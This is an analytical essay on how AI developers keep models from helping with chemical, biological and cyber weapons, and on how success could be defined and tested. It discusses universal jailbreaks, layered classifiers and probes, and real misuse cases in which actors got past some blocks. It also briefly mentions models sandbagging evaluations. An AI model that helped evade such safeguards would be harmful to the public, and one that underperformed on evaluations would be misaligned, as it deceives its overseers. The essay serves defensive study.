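# Making AI hard to use for building weapons: what would count as success, and what would show it

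## What kinds of help must be prevented, and how do safeguards work?

A large language model is an AI system that learns from a large body of text and then answers questions, writes software and, increasingly, operates other programs on a user's behalf. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. They can discuss chemistry, microbiology and computer security well enough to help working specialists, and some of that help would also be useful to someone trying to build a weapon or break into a computer network. The companies forbid that use and build safeguards, which are measures that keep users from getting harmful help from a model. The weapons covered are chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE), and developers usually group serious cyberattacks with them.

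### Why developers single out weapons

Attacks with biological weapons are very rare, and the usual explanation is that few people have both the skill and the motive. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest bioweapon attack in the country's modern history. A model that supplies expertise on request could give the skill to people who already have the motive. An earlier version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the document in which Anthropic sets out its safety commitments, set a threshold at significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, on the grounds that such help could greatly increase the number of people able to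 cause this sort of damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match.

The rarity of attacks also supports a more relaxed view. If thousands of trained biologists never attempt one, motive may be what is scarce, and giving more people expertise would change little. But we don't know how many people have the motive and lack only the skill, which is the number that matters. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist quoted in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, says there is not yet a scientific consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology.

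Some CBRNE weapons are also a higher priority than others. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can speed up their development much more than it can for nuclear and radiological weapons, where access to materials is the bottleneck. The report gives priority to pathogens with pandemic potential, arguing that a chemical attacker would probably have to mount many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, and that each attack is a chance for detection. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, judges that even the most damaging cyberattack would not come near causing human extinction, though it might give someone access to other weapons that could.

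### Who might ask

Developers organise this work around threat models, which describe who might cause harm, with what resources and by what route. For each one, they try to estimate uplift, meaning how much having the AI, rather than only other tools, increases a person's chance of success or the expected harm. A fact that anyone can find in a library therefore gives almost no uplift, however alarming it looks.

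The least capable users are novices, who have little relevant training and small budgets. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defines a model as having "High" biological capability when it could give meaningful assistance to novices with basic relevant training. A skilled individual already has most of the knowledge and needs help only at a few difficult points, so their requests are fewer and read like a colleague's. Funded groups can divide the work, buy equipment and tolerate refusals. States have their own laboratories and engineers, can run their own models, and may be able to steal someone else's.

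The same barrier does different things to each of them. Anthropic's February report assumes that a non-expert would need "substantial and persistent guidance", meaning dozens of queries over weeks or months. If that is right, safeguards need not stop every answer. They need to interrupt often enough that the novice never gets sustained help, and a novice without help may have no other way forward. (Anthropic concedes that it cannot rule out the alternative, in which one good session yields a plan that the person then carries out alone.)

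A better-resourced group can turn to other tools when it loses access to a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic banned the accounts. By then the cell had built an offline simulation toolkit that needed neither Claude nor commercial engineering software, so it could continue the project, though without Claude's fast programming. A China-based researcher in the same document, who was building targeting software for electronic warfare, had been running a self-hosted model alongside Claude.

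These cases involve conventional weapons, and Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so they are little evidence of how often such things happen or how a biological project would go. They do suggest that a refusal is unlikely to end a funded programme. Delay still has some value, since it costs the programme money and gives other people time to notice. But a developer who claims to have "prevented misuse" should say whose misuse it prevented. Anthropic designed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly to keep novices from recreating known biological weapons, because those models were far from able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic no longer describes its current models as that limited.

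### What kinds of help

Facts are the simplest kind of help. Early sceptics said a chatbot could offer nothing that a search engine did not, and for single facts they were largely right. But Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risk, told Transformer that there is still a stark difference between getting a synthesis by typing one question and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

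Planning covers the order of the work, procurement and logistics. It gets less attention than laboratory science and perhaps deserves more. The cult Aum Shinrikyo succeeded in making sarin but released it badly when it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 14 people and might have killed hundreds had the release gone better. Most evaluations of biological risk test whether a model can guide someone through producing an agent. Götting calls the operational side less well understood.

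Troubleshooting means working out why something failed and what to change. Supervisors give students this help, which is hard to get from a textbook because textbooks describe the case where everything works. OpenAI names laboratory troubleshooting and detailed step-by-step instructions as the material that is risky in the wrong hands.

Help with design, which means making something new or worse than what exists, has so far come mostly from software other than chatbots. Biological design tools such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predict the structures of proteins, and related tools propose new ones. Most of them are open source and have no guardrails, but they are hard to use without expertise. A reporter for Transformer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a protein in AlphaFold's database and could do little with the result. But Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience,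 a British think tank, expects AI agents to run such tools for their users and explain the output in plain language, which could remove that barrier. If he is right, a chatbot's safeguards will have to cover design as well.

AI acts most autonomously in cyber operations. In most of the cyber cases in Anthropic's September document, the AI executed or coordinated the attack, while people picked the targets and reviewed the results. One espionage group, whose activity Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state activity, used AI agents that rebuilt its malicious software whenever a security product detected it. In such operations the model supplies labour as much as knowledge, and even skilled groups run short of labour.

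None of the five kinds of help produces a physical weapon by itself. Somebody must still obtain materials and equipment and do the work by hand. Part of laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, the ability to turn theory into practice, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. People disagree about how much protection this gives. Anthropic's February report cites expert disagreement over tacit knowledge as one reason the company is unsure what its models would contribute in the real world, and OpenAI says of laboratories and sensitive materials that the barriers "are not absolute". Some firms that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, but no law required them to when the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) appeared. Cyberattacks have no laboratory stage, so there are far fewer obstacles between help and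 harm.

### Why a single request rarely reveals intent

Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told The Irish Times that the information used to create a bioweapon "is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine". Because of this dual-use problem, a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may send identical requests, which makes it impossible to distinguish them by the text alone.

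The problem gets worse as the work gets more ordinary. One actor Anthropic banned, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, used Claude to buy restricted goods through third countries. The requests were for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. Each looked mundane on its own, as Anthropic admits, but the combination was harmful.

If harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one biology question in 100,000 comes from someone with harmful intent, and that a filter catches every one of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. The filter would then flag about 100 innocent people for each true catch. The 0.1% figure is plausible, since *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a technical paper on Anthropic's filters, compares its systems at that refusal rate for a general collection of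 chatbot conversations. The rate of false alarms would presumably be higher among biologists.

Developers therefore decide what to withhold mostly by content. OpenAI trains its models to answer the general public's dual-use questions with high-level explanations and to withhold the detail a novice would need. This rule doesn't require anyone to guess a user's motive, but it also keeps that detail from honest researchers, so the large developers also run trusted-access programmes for vetted users.

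### The layers

The safeguards described below apply to hosted models, which run on the developer's own computers, so every request and answer passes through systems the developer controls. Most of these safeguards do not apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, finds that the safety frameworks of all its member firms include refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs. Practice varies more for the other safeguards.

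In refusal training, developers show a model examples of requests it should decline, then reward it for responses that human raters, or AI systems applying written principles, prefer. The model processes the whole conversation, so it can respond to context. But the training changes the model's behaviour without removing the underlying capability. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safeguarded model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. According to Anthropic's February report, many effective universal jailbreaks are widely known and defeat refusal training in most current models that have no further protection. Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data or by "unlearning" it afterwards. Filtering tends to remove useful biology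 too, and users who can retrain the model can often reverse unlearning with modest effort.

Classifiers are separate models that score text for harmful content and block it. An input classifier reads only the user's words, and an output classifier reads only the answer, so each misses harm that is apparent only when the two are read together. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the company's original pair cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic later replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer in the context of the question. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful attempts by more than half, but it required 50% more computation. An exchange classifier still reads only the current conversation, not what the user asked last month from another account.

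Monitoring a model's internal signals reduced the computation that safeguards need. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and treats the total as a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. Anthropic's production system runs a probe on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger check that combines the probe with a classifier. Together, these steps add roughly 1% to the computation. Anthropic also argues that internal activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output, and found that the probe and the external classifier catch different things. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes training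 the probe on scores from an existing classifier, so the probe will probably also miss topics that the classifier's written rules leave out.

Slower monitoring happens after the answer has gone out. It can use more computing power, because nobody is waiting, and it can follow an account over time, which is the only way to notice a project whose parts all look innocent. OpenAI describes automated review, then human review where necessary, then suspension of the account and, in egregious cases, a report to the police. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), a company representative said the standard required is "near perfection", with people quickly catching whatever the automated systems miss. Anthropic's October 2024 plan, kept on its policy-tracking page (Anthropic, 2026), made slower monitoring one of four main layers, but by February 2026 the company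 had played it down as a defence against chemical and biological misuse because it had not found the results actionable enough.

Identity checks deter people who don't want their names attached to a request, and they make a ban harder to evade. But stolen documents can defeat them, and they don't show the developer what a person intends. Location blocks are weaker still, and Russia-based actors in Anthropic's September cases had routed around them. A ban closes the accounts that investigators can link to an actor, but it can't take back code or advice the actor has already saved.

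The last layer is finding and fixing weaknesses in the others. Developers engage red teams, groups of people who try to defeat the safeguards, to measure how strong they are and find what needs fixing. OpenAI pairs skilled attackers with biologists because, it notes, most such attackers cannot judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, and most biologists have no experience of attacking models. Anthropic also pays outsiders up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak against its biological classifiers, and says that more than 100 of them take part in an average month. Developers then retrain the classifiers on the attacks that are found. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* adds that OpenAI also watches social media to find weaknesses.

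These safeguards do nothing for traffic that bypasses them, however good they are. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's blocking classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where about 50,000 contractors generated the 133 million chats.

### One request on its way through

Suppose a novice asks a service that combines the layers above for help troubleshooting laboratory work on a dangerous pathogen. The account has already passed any identity and location checks. As the model processes the question, the probe scores it, and a high score sends the exchange to the stronger classifier. The model itself will most likely refuse. If a jailbreak has got past the refusal training, the model begins to answer, but the classifier updates its score as the words appear and can stop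 the answer partway. Some services switch to a different model instead. Anthropic's Fable, for example, passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model that the company considers safer for those subjects. A block can also trigger a review, which can lead to a ban.

If every check fails, the novice gets an answer, and no later fix can take it back. A red-teamer may report the same jailbreak the following week, but the patch will protect only against later attempts.

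A novice needs dozens of answers. If safeguards let 90% of harmful requests through, each independently of the others, the chance of 30 in a row getting through is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. A blocked user can rephrase and try again, though every failed attempt leaves something for a reviewer to find. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which is why the Frontier Model Forum recommends layers with uncorrelated failures. A universal jailbreak makes failures correlated, because a method that gets the first answer will probably get the thirtieth too.

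## What would count as success?

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky wrote a primer for the Carnegie Endowment on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has some dangerous capability. His example was a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. He wrote that the developer of such a model must ensure that "there are no easy ways for consumers to elicit" that kind of help.

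Few people would object to the goal of making AI hard to use for building weapons. But it is much less useful as a standard, because two honest people could disagree, from the same test results, about whether the developer had met it.

### What "no easy ways" leaves open

Consumers differ greatly in skill. Someone who attacks models for a living might take an afternoon to get past a safeguard that would make a novice give up. But the skilled person can post the method for novices to copy. A developer who defines success as "no easy ways for a novice" therefore has to count methods that novices can find online as well as those they can invent themselves.

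The phrase "hard to use" also doesn't specify how much time or money misuse should take. A method of getting around the safeguards that takes two days and $500 would put off a curious teenager, but it would be trivial for someone who has spent half a year planning an attack. How long the method keeps working matters too. If a novice needs sustained help, as Anthropic assumes, a method that stops working after three days does limited damage, but if one good session is enough, three days is far too long.

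A definition of success also needs a baseline against which to compare the model's help. To decide whether a model is dangerous, Karnofsky imagines an experiment in which people without expertise try to produce a weapon with the model's help, while a control group tries with search engines and textbooks. Nobody could run this experiment, but it specifies the baseline. The "no easy ways" standard for safeguards doesn't. Under that standard, a safeguard could count as successful for withholding information that is readily available on a website, even though this wouldn't make a weapon any harder to build.

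Later in the same primer, Karnofsky tightened the wording to say that the developer may deploy the model only where "a determined actor would reliably fail to elicit such advice". His notes use numbers to define when a model counts as dangerous. They describe a malicious actor with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and they count more than 10%, for example, as a "substantial chance" of success. He doesn't specify a budget for the determined actor who is supposed to fail. A developer could therefore adopt his sentence without agreeing that the two actors are the same, although that is the natural assumption.

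### Five candidate criteria

There are at least five ways to make the goal more precise:

1. Nobody knows of a working jailbreak.
2. Evading the safeguards costs more than a stated actor would pay.
3. The expected harm from the model is below a fixed threshold.
4. The model adds no risk compared with a world without it.
5. The safeguards are as good as the best in the industry.

Each of them gives a sensible answer in most cases and a bad one in some.

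**No known jailbreak.** This criterion is close to the test Karnofsky suggests, in which a red team certifies the safeguards only if it has tried and failed to get dangerous help. It is attractive because a single counterexample shows that a developer has not met it. But the result depends on how hard people look for jailbreaks. A developer that pays outsiders to find them, as Anthropic does, will hear about some and fail, while a competitor with weaker safeguards will pass if it has no red team to find any. The criterion is also too strict in one respect, since a jailbreak that takes an expert three weeks and produces one garbled answer counts as much as a paragraph that anyone can paste in.

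A partial remedy is to specify how hard the developer has to look. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal of having, by January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks in the company's chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic reports that it met the goal on October 6, 2026, with an automated system that it compared with the bounties it had run from April to September. If that is right, a statement from Anthropic that it knows of no jailbreak would be stronger evidence than the same statement from a company with three testers. But Anthropic assessed its own result, and a better search also makes it less likely that a developer can honestly say it knows of none.

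**Safeguards could count as successful if getting past them takes more effort than a specified actor would be willing to make.** Jailbreaks could still exist under this standard. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, takes this approach. It describes how a developer could use red-teaming to estimate the effort a malicious actor would need to get past the developer's safeguards.

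The cost of misuse is hard to measure when others can reuse one attacker's work. Suppose a skilled attacker spends 300 hours, worth $100 each, on a universal jailbreak and then publishes it. The first use costs $30,000. If a thousand people copy the method, the average cost falls to about $30, and the copiers themselves pay nothing. A developer that reports only what its red team spent would still report $30,000. The relevant number is the cost of the cheapest method available to the actor at the time, including any already in circulation.

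This is probably the central case for biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its security measures at that level need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company argued that it was worried about large numbers of users having access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them that access.

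Measuring how hard a safeguard is to evade also leaves out how many people try. A safeguard that stops 99 attackers in 100 may be good enough against five attackers, but it isn't against five thousand, because about 50 would get through.

**Expected harm stays below a fixed threshold.** Expected harm is the sum of the damage from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. It takes account of the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they would do, so it comes closest to what people care about. But it is hard to verify for very rare, very large disasters. Karnofsky's primer cites an estimate that by 2024 Covid-19 had reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion relative to earlier forecasts. Under a hypothetical threshold of $1 billion of expected harm a year, a developer counting only lost output would have to show that its model causes a pandemic of that size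 less than once in 13,800 years. No track record could distinguish that rate from once in 1,000 years. The result will therefore depend on judgements about the inputs, and if the developer does the calculation, a company that wants to release the model makes those judgements.

A threshold for each model also doesn't limit the total harm from all models. Ten developers could each stay just below it and together cause nearly ten times the harm it allows any one of them.

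A fixed threshold also ignores benefits, and some people will think that a model which speeds up vaccine research should be allowed more risk than one which writes advertisements. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes instead that protections should reduce expected damage by enough to outweigh their downsides, including delays and restrictions on beneficial uses. This seems right in theory, but in practice it requires an uncertain estimate of benefits as well as one of risk, and a developer could justify weak safeguards by being optimistic about the benefits.

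One possible criterion is that a model **adds no risk over a world without it**. Companies can each meet this criterion while together creating a risk. Suppose three companies release equally capable and equally badly guarded models in the same month. If any one model were removed, an attacker would use one of the other two, so each company can truthfully claim that its own model adds no risk. Yet if none of the three existed, the attacker would have no help. The baseline risk also rises with each release, so a model that would have added a great deal of risk in one year adds little the next.

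Anthropic allows some reasoning of this kind, which it calls marginal risk analysis, under certain conditions. It has committed to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If the analysis plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body.

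The same policy keeps the baseline from rising by fixing it at 2023. To decide whether a model can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons, Anthropic compares it with "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". Developers therefore cannot excuse a new model by saying that last month's releases give similar help. But the comparison becomes less realistic over time, and eventually a developer will be blamed for help that is available everywhere.

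One standard for success is that a company's safeguards are **as good as the best in the industry**. Applying it doesn't require estimating the probability of a pandemic, but even the best safeguards may be poor. According to Karnofsky's primer, in 2024 users could jailbreak language models into cooperating with nearly any task, yet the company with the strongest safeguards that year would have met this standard.

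It is also hard to tell which developer's safeguards are best. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from GovAI, a research organisation, finds "no agreed way" to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. This is partly because a developer may offer one model with different safeguards on different platforms, so a model may not have a single set of safeguards to evaluate. The report recommends shared benchmarks, with results broken down by type of biological risk and published alongside the rate at which the safeguards block harmless requests. Publishing that rate would show whether a developer scored well only because its model refuses to discuss biology.

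Anthropic has a version of this criterion. For models powerful enough to automate AI research, it promises to match or exceed its competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay development and deployment until it can. The promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This condition prevents a race to match bad safeguards, but it also means that this particular promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors is careless.

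A workable standard probably needs to consider both how hard the safeguards are to evade and how much harm to expect. Testers can measure the difficulty of evasion, at least roughly, and the expected harm gives a reason to require a particular level of difficulty. The comparisons with other developers matter for deciding whether to release a model, but I don't think they show whether its safeguards work.

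### From a requirement to a verdict

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step process that a developer could use with almost any of these criteria.

The developer begins by stating what its safeguards have to achieve. The institute suggests taking each prohibition in the developer's usage policy and rewriting it as a requirement for the safeguards. For example, "Users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks" becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from doing so. This makes the developer responsible for preventing attacks, so a user who carries one out has broken the policy, and the developer has also failed to meet its requirement. The institute adds that the developer should name the threat actors it is considering and state its assumptions.

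Next, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use, which the institute groups into three types. System safeguards stop someone with access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep threat actors out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. The grouping leaves out protection against theft of the model. Because maintenance is easy to forget, listing it separately is useful. A classifier that nobody retrains will get weaker as attackers learn about it.

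The third step is to collect evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for example from red-teaming, automated attacks, or running the safeguards on existing sets of harmful requests. The institute wants third parties either to gather some of this evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. The developer then plans how to repeat the assessment, since new jailbreaks will appear after release. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will keep meeting it. The institute would like developers to show this justification to outside reviewers and publish it, redacted if necessary.

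Much of the value of the five steps comes from their order, because a developer that states its requirement before seeing the results can't adjust it to fit them. But the steps don't prevent a developer from choosing an easy requirement and honestly meeting it. The institute addresses this problem in its later work on actionable evaluations, which considers which measurements to use and what threshold on them corresponds to a given level of risk. That work includes a worked example of a safety case, a structured argument that uses red-teaming results to estimate how far the safeguards discourage real attempts.

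The institute also points out that safeguards are only one way to make a deployment safe. A developer might instead show that its model could not give dangerous help even without safeguards, or society might strengthen the targets of attack, such as the software that runs critical infrastructure.

### A requirement that a developer could fail

The institute's rewritten sentence is still too absolute to test. If safeguards "must prevent users" from mounting attacks, then a single success by any user is a failure, and every developer has already failed. Arriving at a useful criterion takes several more decisions. The following example uses biology, and its numbers are illustrative.

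Start with a policy sentence such as "users may not use the model to develop biological weapons". The actor can be Karnofsky's, with a college education, no specialist training, $50,000 and six months. That money and time have to cover the whole project, including the laboratory work, so suppose that the actor could spend up to $10,000 and eight weeks on getting past the safeguards. The harm is a pandemic, which no one can test for directly. A stand-in would be a confidential set of 100 questions, written by biologists, on the points where a novice would need help. Thirty correct answers could count as sustained help. The period might be the first year after release. This gives:

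> People with a college education and no training in biology may spend up to $10,000 and eight weeks trying to evade the model's safeguards, using any method they can find or buy. For twelve months after release, fewer than 10% of them can get correct answers from the model to 30 or more of the 100 questions.

The last sentence covers published jailbreaks, because a method that someone else has already developed is within the actor's budget once it is published. The 10% limit is slightly stricter than Karnofsky's figure, which is for the chance of producing and releasing a weapon, including the physical work.

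If the requirement specifies a maximum success rate, a developer can calculate how much testing would support a claim to meet it. If the true success rate were 10%, the chance that 29 independent testers would all fail is 0.9 to the power of 29, or just under 5%. So a developer needs 29 failures and no successes to claim, with the usual 95% confidence, that the rate is below 10%. Ten failures would be too few, since ten testers would all fail about a third of the time at a 10% success rate. One success among the 29 would leave the claim unproven, though it would not refute it. Claiming a rate below 1% would take 299 failures and no successes.

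The results from these 29 people would apply only to the weeks in which they tried. To cover a year, the developer would have to repeat the exercise at intervals, and probably also whenever someone published a promising new method.

One could object that the testers may be less motivated than a real attacker, or that thirty correct answers may be more than an attacker needs, or useless without someone to explain them. Karnofsky describes a more realistic test, called a limit eval, in which an AI model guides an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Testers could try the same task with the safeguards switched on, though this would be slow and expensive. One could also object that 10% is far too high, given what a single success could do. But people can argue about particular numbers and change them, which they couldn't do with a standard as vague as "no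 easy ways".

The requirement also covers only one actor. A developer making a claim about funded groups would need a second requirement with a much larger budget, or it could say openly that it makes no such claim.

### What developers have promised

Developers' published standards are considerably looser than the example. The looseness began with the descriptions of which capabilities trigger the safeguards. Karnofsky complained in 2024 that phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", from OpenAI's framework, left a lot of room for interpretation. He didn't blame the companies much, since the research to support something better could have taken years. The vagueness did little harm while models failed even easy tests of dangerous knowledge, because such models were below the threshold on almost any reading.

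The standards for the safeguards have a similar problem. In the table below, Google DeepMind's wording comes from the 2024 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, as reproduced in the Carnegie Endowment primer. OpenAI's comes from its Preparedness Framework, part of which appeared in January 2026 in The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*. Two of Anthropic's entries come from its current policy and one from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

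| Developer | Operative words | What would show the standard unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Dangerous models "will not be deployed without appropriate deployment mitigations" | Release with no safeguards; otherwise a dispute about "appropriate" |
| OpenAI, as of January 2026 | "safeguards against misuse meeting High standard" before external deployment | Release of a High model whose safeguards fall short of OpenAI's own standard |
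| Anthropic, May 2025 | Measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels" | An estimate of risk above the acceptable level, once someone states that level |
| Anthropic, July 2026, company plan | Classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" | The same attacks succeeding more often against the new classifiers than the old |
| Anthropic, July 2026, advice to the industry | Users "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" | An increase in likelihood that people agree is "significant" |

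Google DeepMind's 2024 framework left the company to judge, case by case, which protections were appropriate for each capability. The company said it intended to link specific protections to specific capabilities in a later version.

OpenAI's earlier wording was easier to test than the wording in the table. In 2024 its framework allowed deployment only of models with a "post-mitigation" risk score of medium or below, meaning the score with safeguards switched on. An outsider who got high-risk help from the public product would have had a good argument that OpenAI had broken its rule. Under the later wording, OpenAI could deploy a High model if its safeguards met the High standard. The same outsider would have to show that the safeguards fell short of that standard, and a single jailbreak might not be enough to show that.

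OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards it would require for the level above, "Critical", when The Decoder reproduced the table. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached Critical in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. If OpenAI settled on those safeguards while Astra was waiting for release, it had an incentive to choose a standard that Astra could meet.

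Anthropic's standard has changed the most. Its May 2025 promise set a fixed threshold without giving the number, and it carried consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that under the original policy Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026 the company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

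The company plan has the most testable wording in the table. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on the protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which include the classifiers. Anyone with both the old and new classifiers could run the same attacks against each and count how many succeed, but only Anthropic is likely to have both. The promise also compares new protections only with past ones, so Anthropic could keep it even if attackers improved faster than its classifiers did.

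The recommendation to the industry is closer to what matters, but harder to test. A developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by using its products or stealing its models. It will probably also need a strong case that its safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". This wording is better than "no easy ways" because it implies that occasional jailbreaks are tolerable but lasting ones are not. However, it sets no limit on how often jailbreaks may succeed or how long they may last. The reference to "product surfaces" also makes it somewhat unclear whether the recommendation covers routes such as the contractor platforms where Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run until April 2026. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continuously, but offers no guarantee.

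For novel weapons, the policy describes the actor as a programme with "millions of dollars available" and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic recommends that developers make even groups like this unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. Its own, more modest plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of topics, and it designed ASL-3 mostly with novices in mind. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if the recommendations describe what safety requires, anything less from Anthropic is presumably insufficient by its own account. He calls version 3.0 of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change it whenever it likes. Anthropic would probably reply that one company's restraint cannot make the industry safe. That may well be true, and it is a reason for going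 ahead despite the risk, but it doesn't show that the safeguards would stop such a programme.

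## How much help can AI give without safeguards?

How strong a safeguard has to be depends on how much the model would help an attacker without it. Testers therefore start with the pre-mitigation model, which has no safeguards and answers every request. Weak safeguards may be enough if this model helps an attacker little more than a search engine does, but if it makes an attack much more likely to succeed, safety depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

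A developer in the first position can make an inability argument, which says that the model isn't capable enough to create an unacceptable risk, whatever people ask of it. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* shows how to write one, using cyberattacks as the example. The developer divides the total risk into combinations of an attacker, a method and a target, such as a non-expert using the model's help to break into critical infrastructure. The developer can concentrate on the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those very probably can't help with harder ones. It then chooses test tasks that stand in for the attacks, runs the model on them, and explains why a poor score reflects a real lack of ability and not some other cause, such as bad prompting by the testers or the model underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

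The institute warns that confidence in this kind of argument should fall as a model's scores approach the threshold for danger. A test that is slightly too hard, or a threshold that is slightly in the wrong place, matters little when a model is far below the threshold but could reverse the conclusion when it is close. The institute also expects arguments about safeguards to keep relying in part on claims about what a model can't do. For example, a developer might say that its safeguards stop novices and that its model couldn't help a state programme much anyway.

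### How an uplift study works

The most direct way to find out how much a model helps is to give it to some people and not to others. Such experiments are sometimes called "human uplift studies", but "uplift" has several meanings in this research, some unrelated to danger. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends dropping the phrase and naming the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison instead, all of which may differ between two studies that both "measure uplift in biology".

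As in the experiment Karnofsky imagined, a control group attempts the same work with ordinary tools, usually the internet with AI blocked. This keeps researchers from crediting the model with successes that people would have had without it. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group is much more talented than the other.

Researchers have to measure uplift with a proxy task, a harmless job that needs similar skills. Making the components of a biological weapon to measure it directly would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Every result therefore depends on how closely the proxy resembles the real task, which is partly a matter of judgement.

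Finally, researchers name a primary endpoint, the one outcome on which they will judge their main claim, before they see any data. If a study measures twenty outcomes, on average one will show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level even if the AI has no effect, so researchers who chose the outcome afterwards could often report a significant result.

### Answering questions

Written tests are the easiest evidence to gather. One of the most widely used is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for one recent model, describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack.

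*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compares people with and without AI on this test and seven other sets of biology tasks. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) On the VCT, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, experts without AI scored 22.2%, and novices with AI scored 27.7%. By May 2026, the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times.

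Strict marking helps explain the experts' low score. Each question offers between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects exactly the true ones. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 on a question with four statements, and about one time in a thousand on a question with ten. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The comparison between novices with AI and novices without it is more informative than the claim that novices beat experts.

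Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate across all eight sets (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so going from about 5% accuracy to over 17% multiplies the odds by roughly four but accuracy by only about three and a half. This is still a large effect, but the written tests had only ten participants, none with a science background, who alternated between using AI and not using it. Another 47 people with technical training did the programming tasks.

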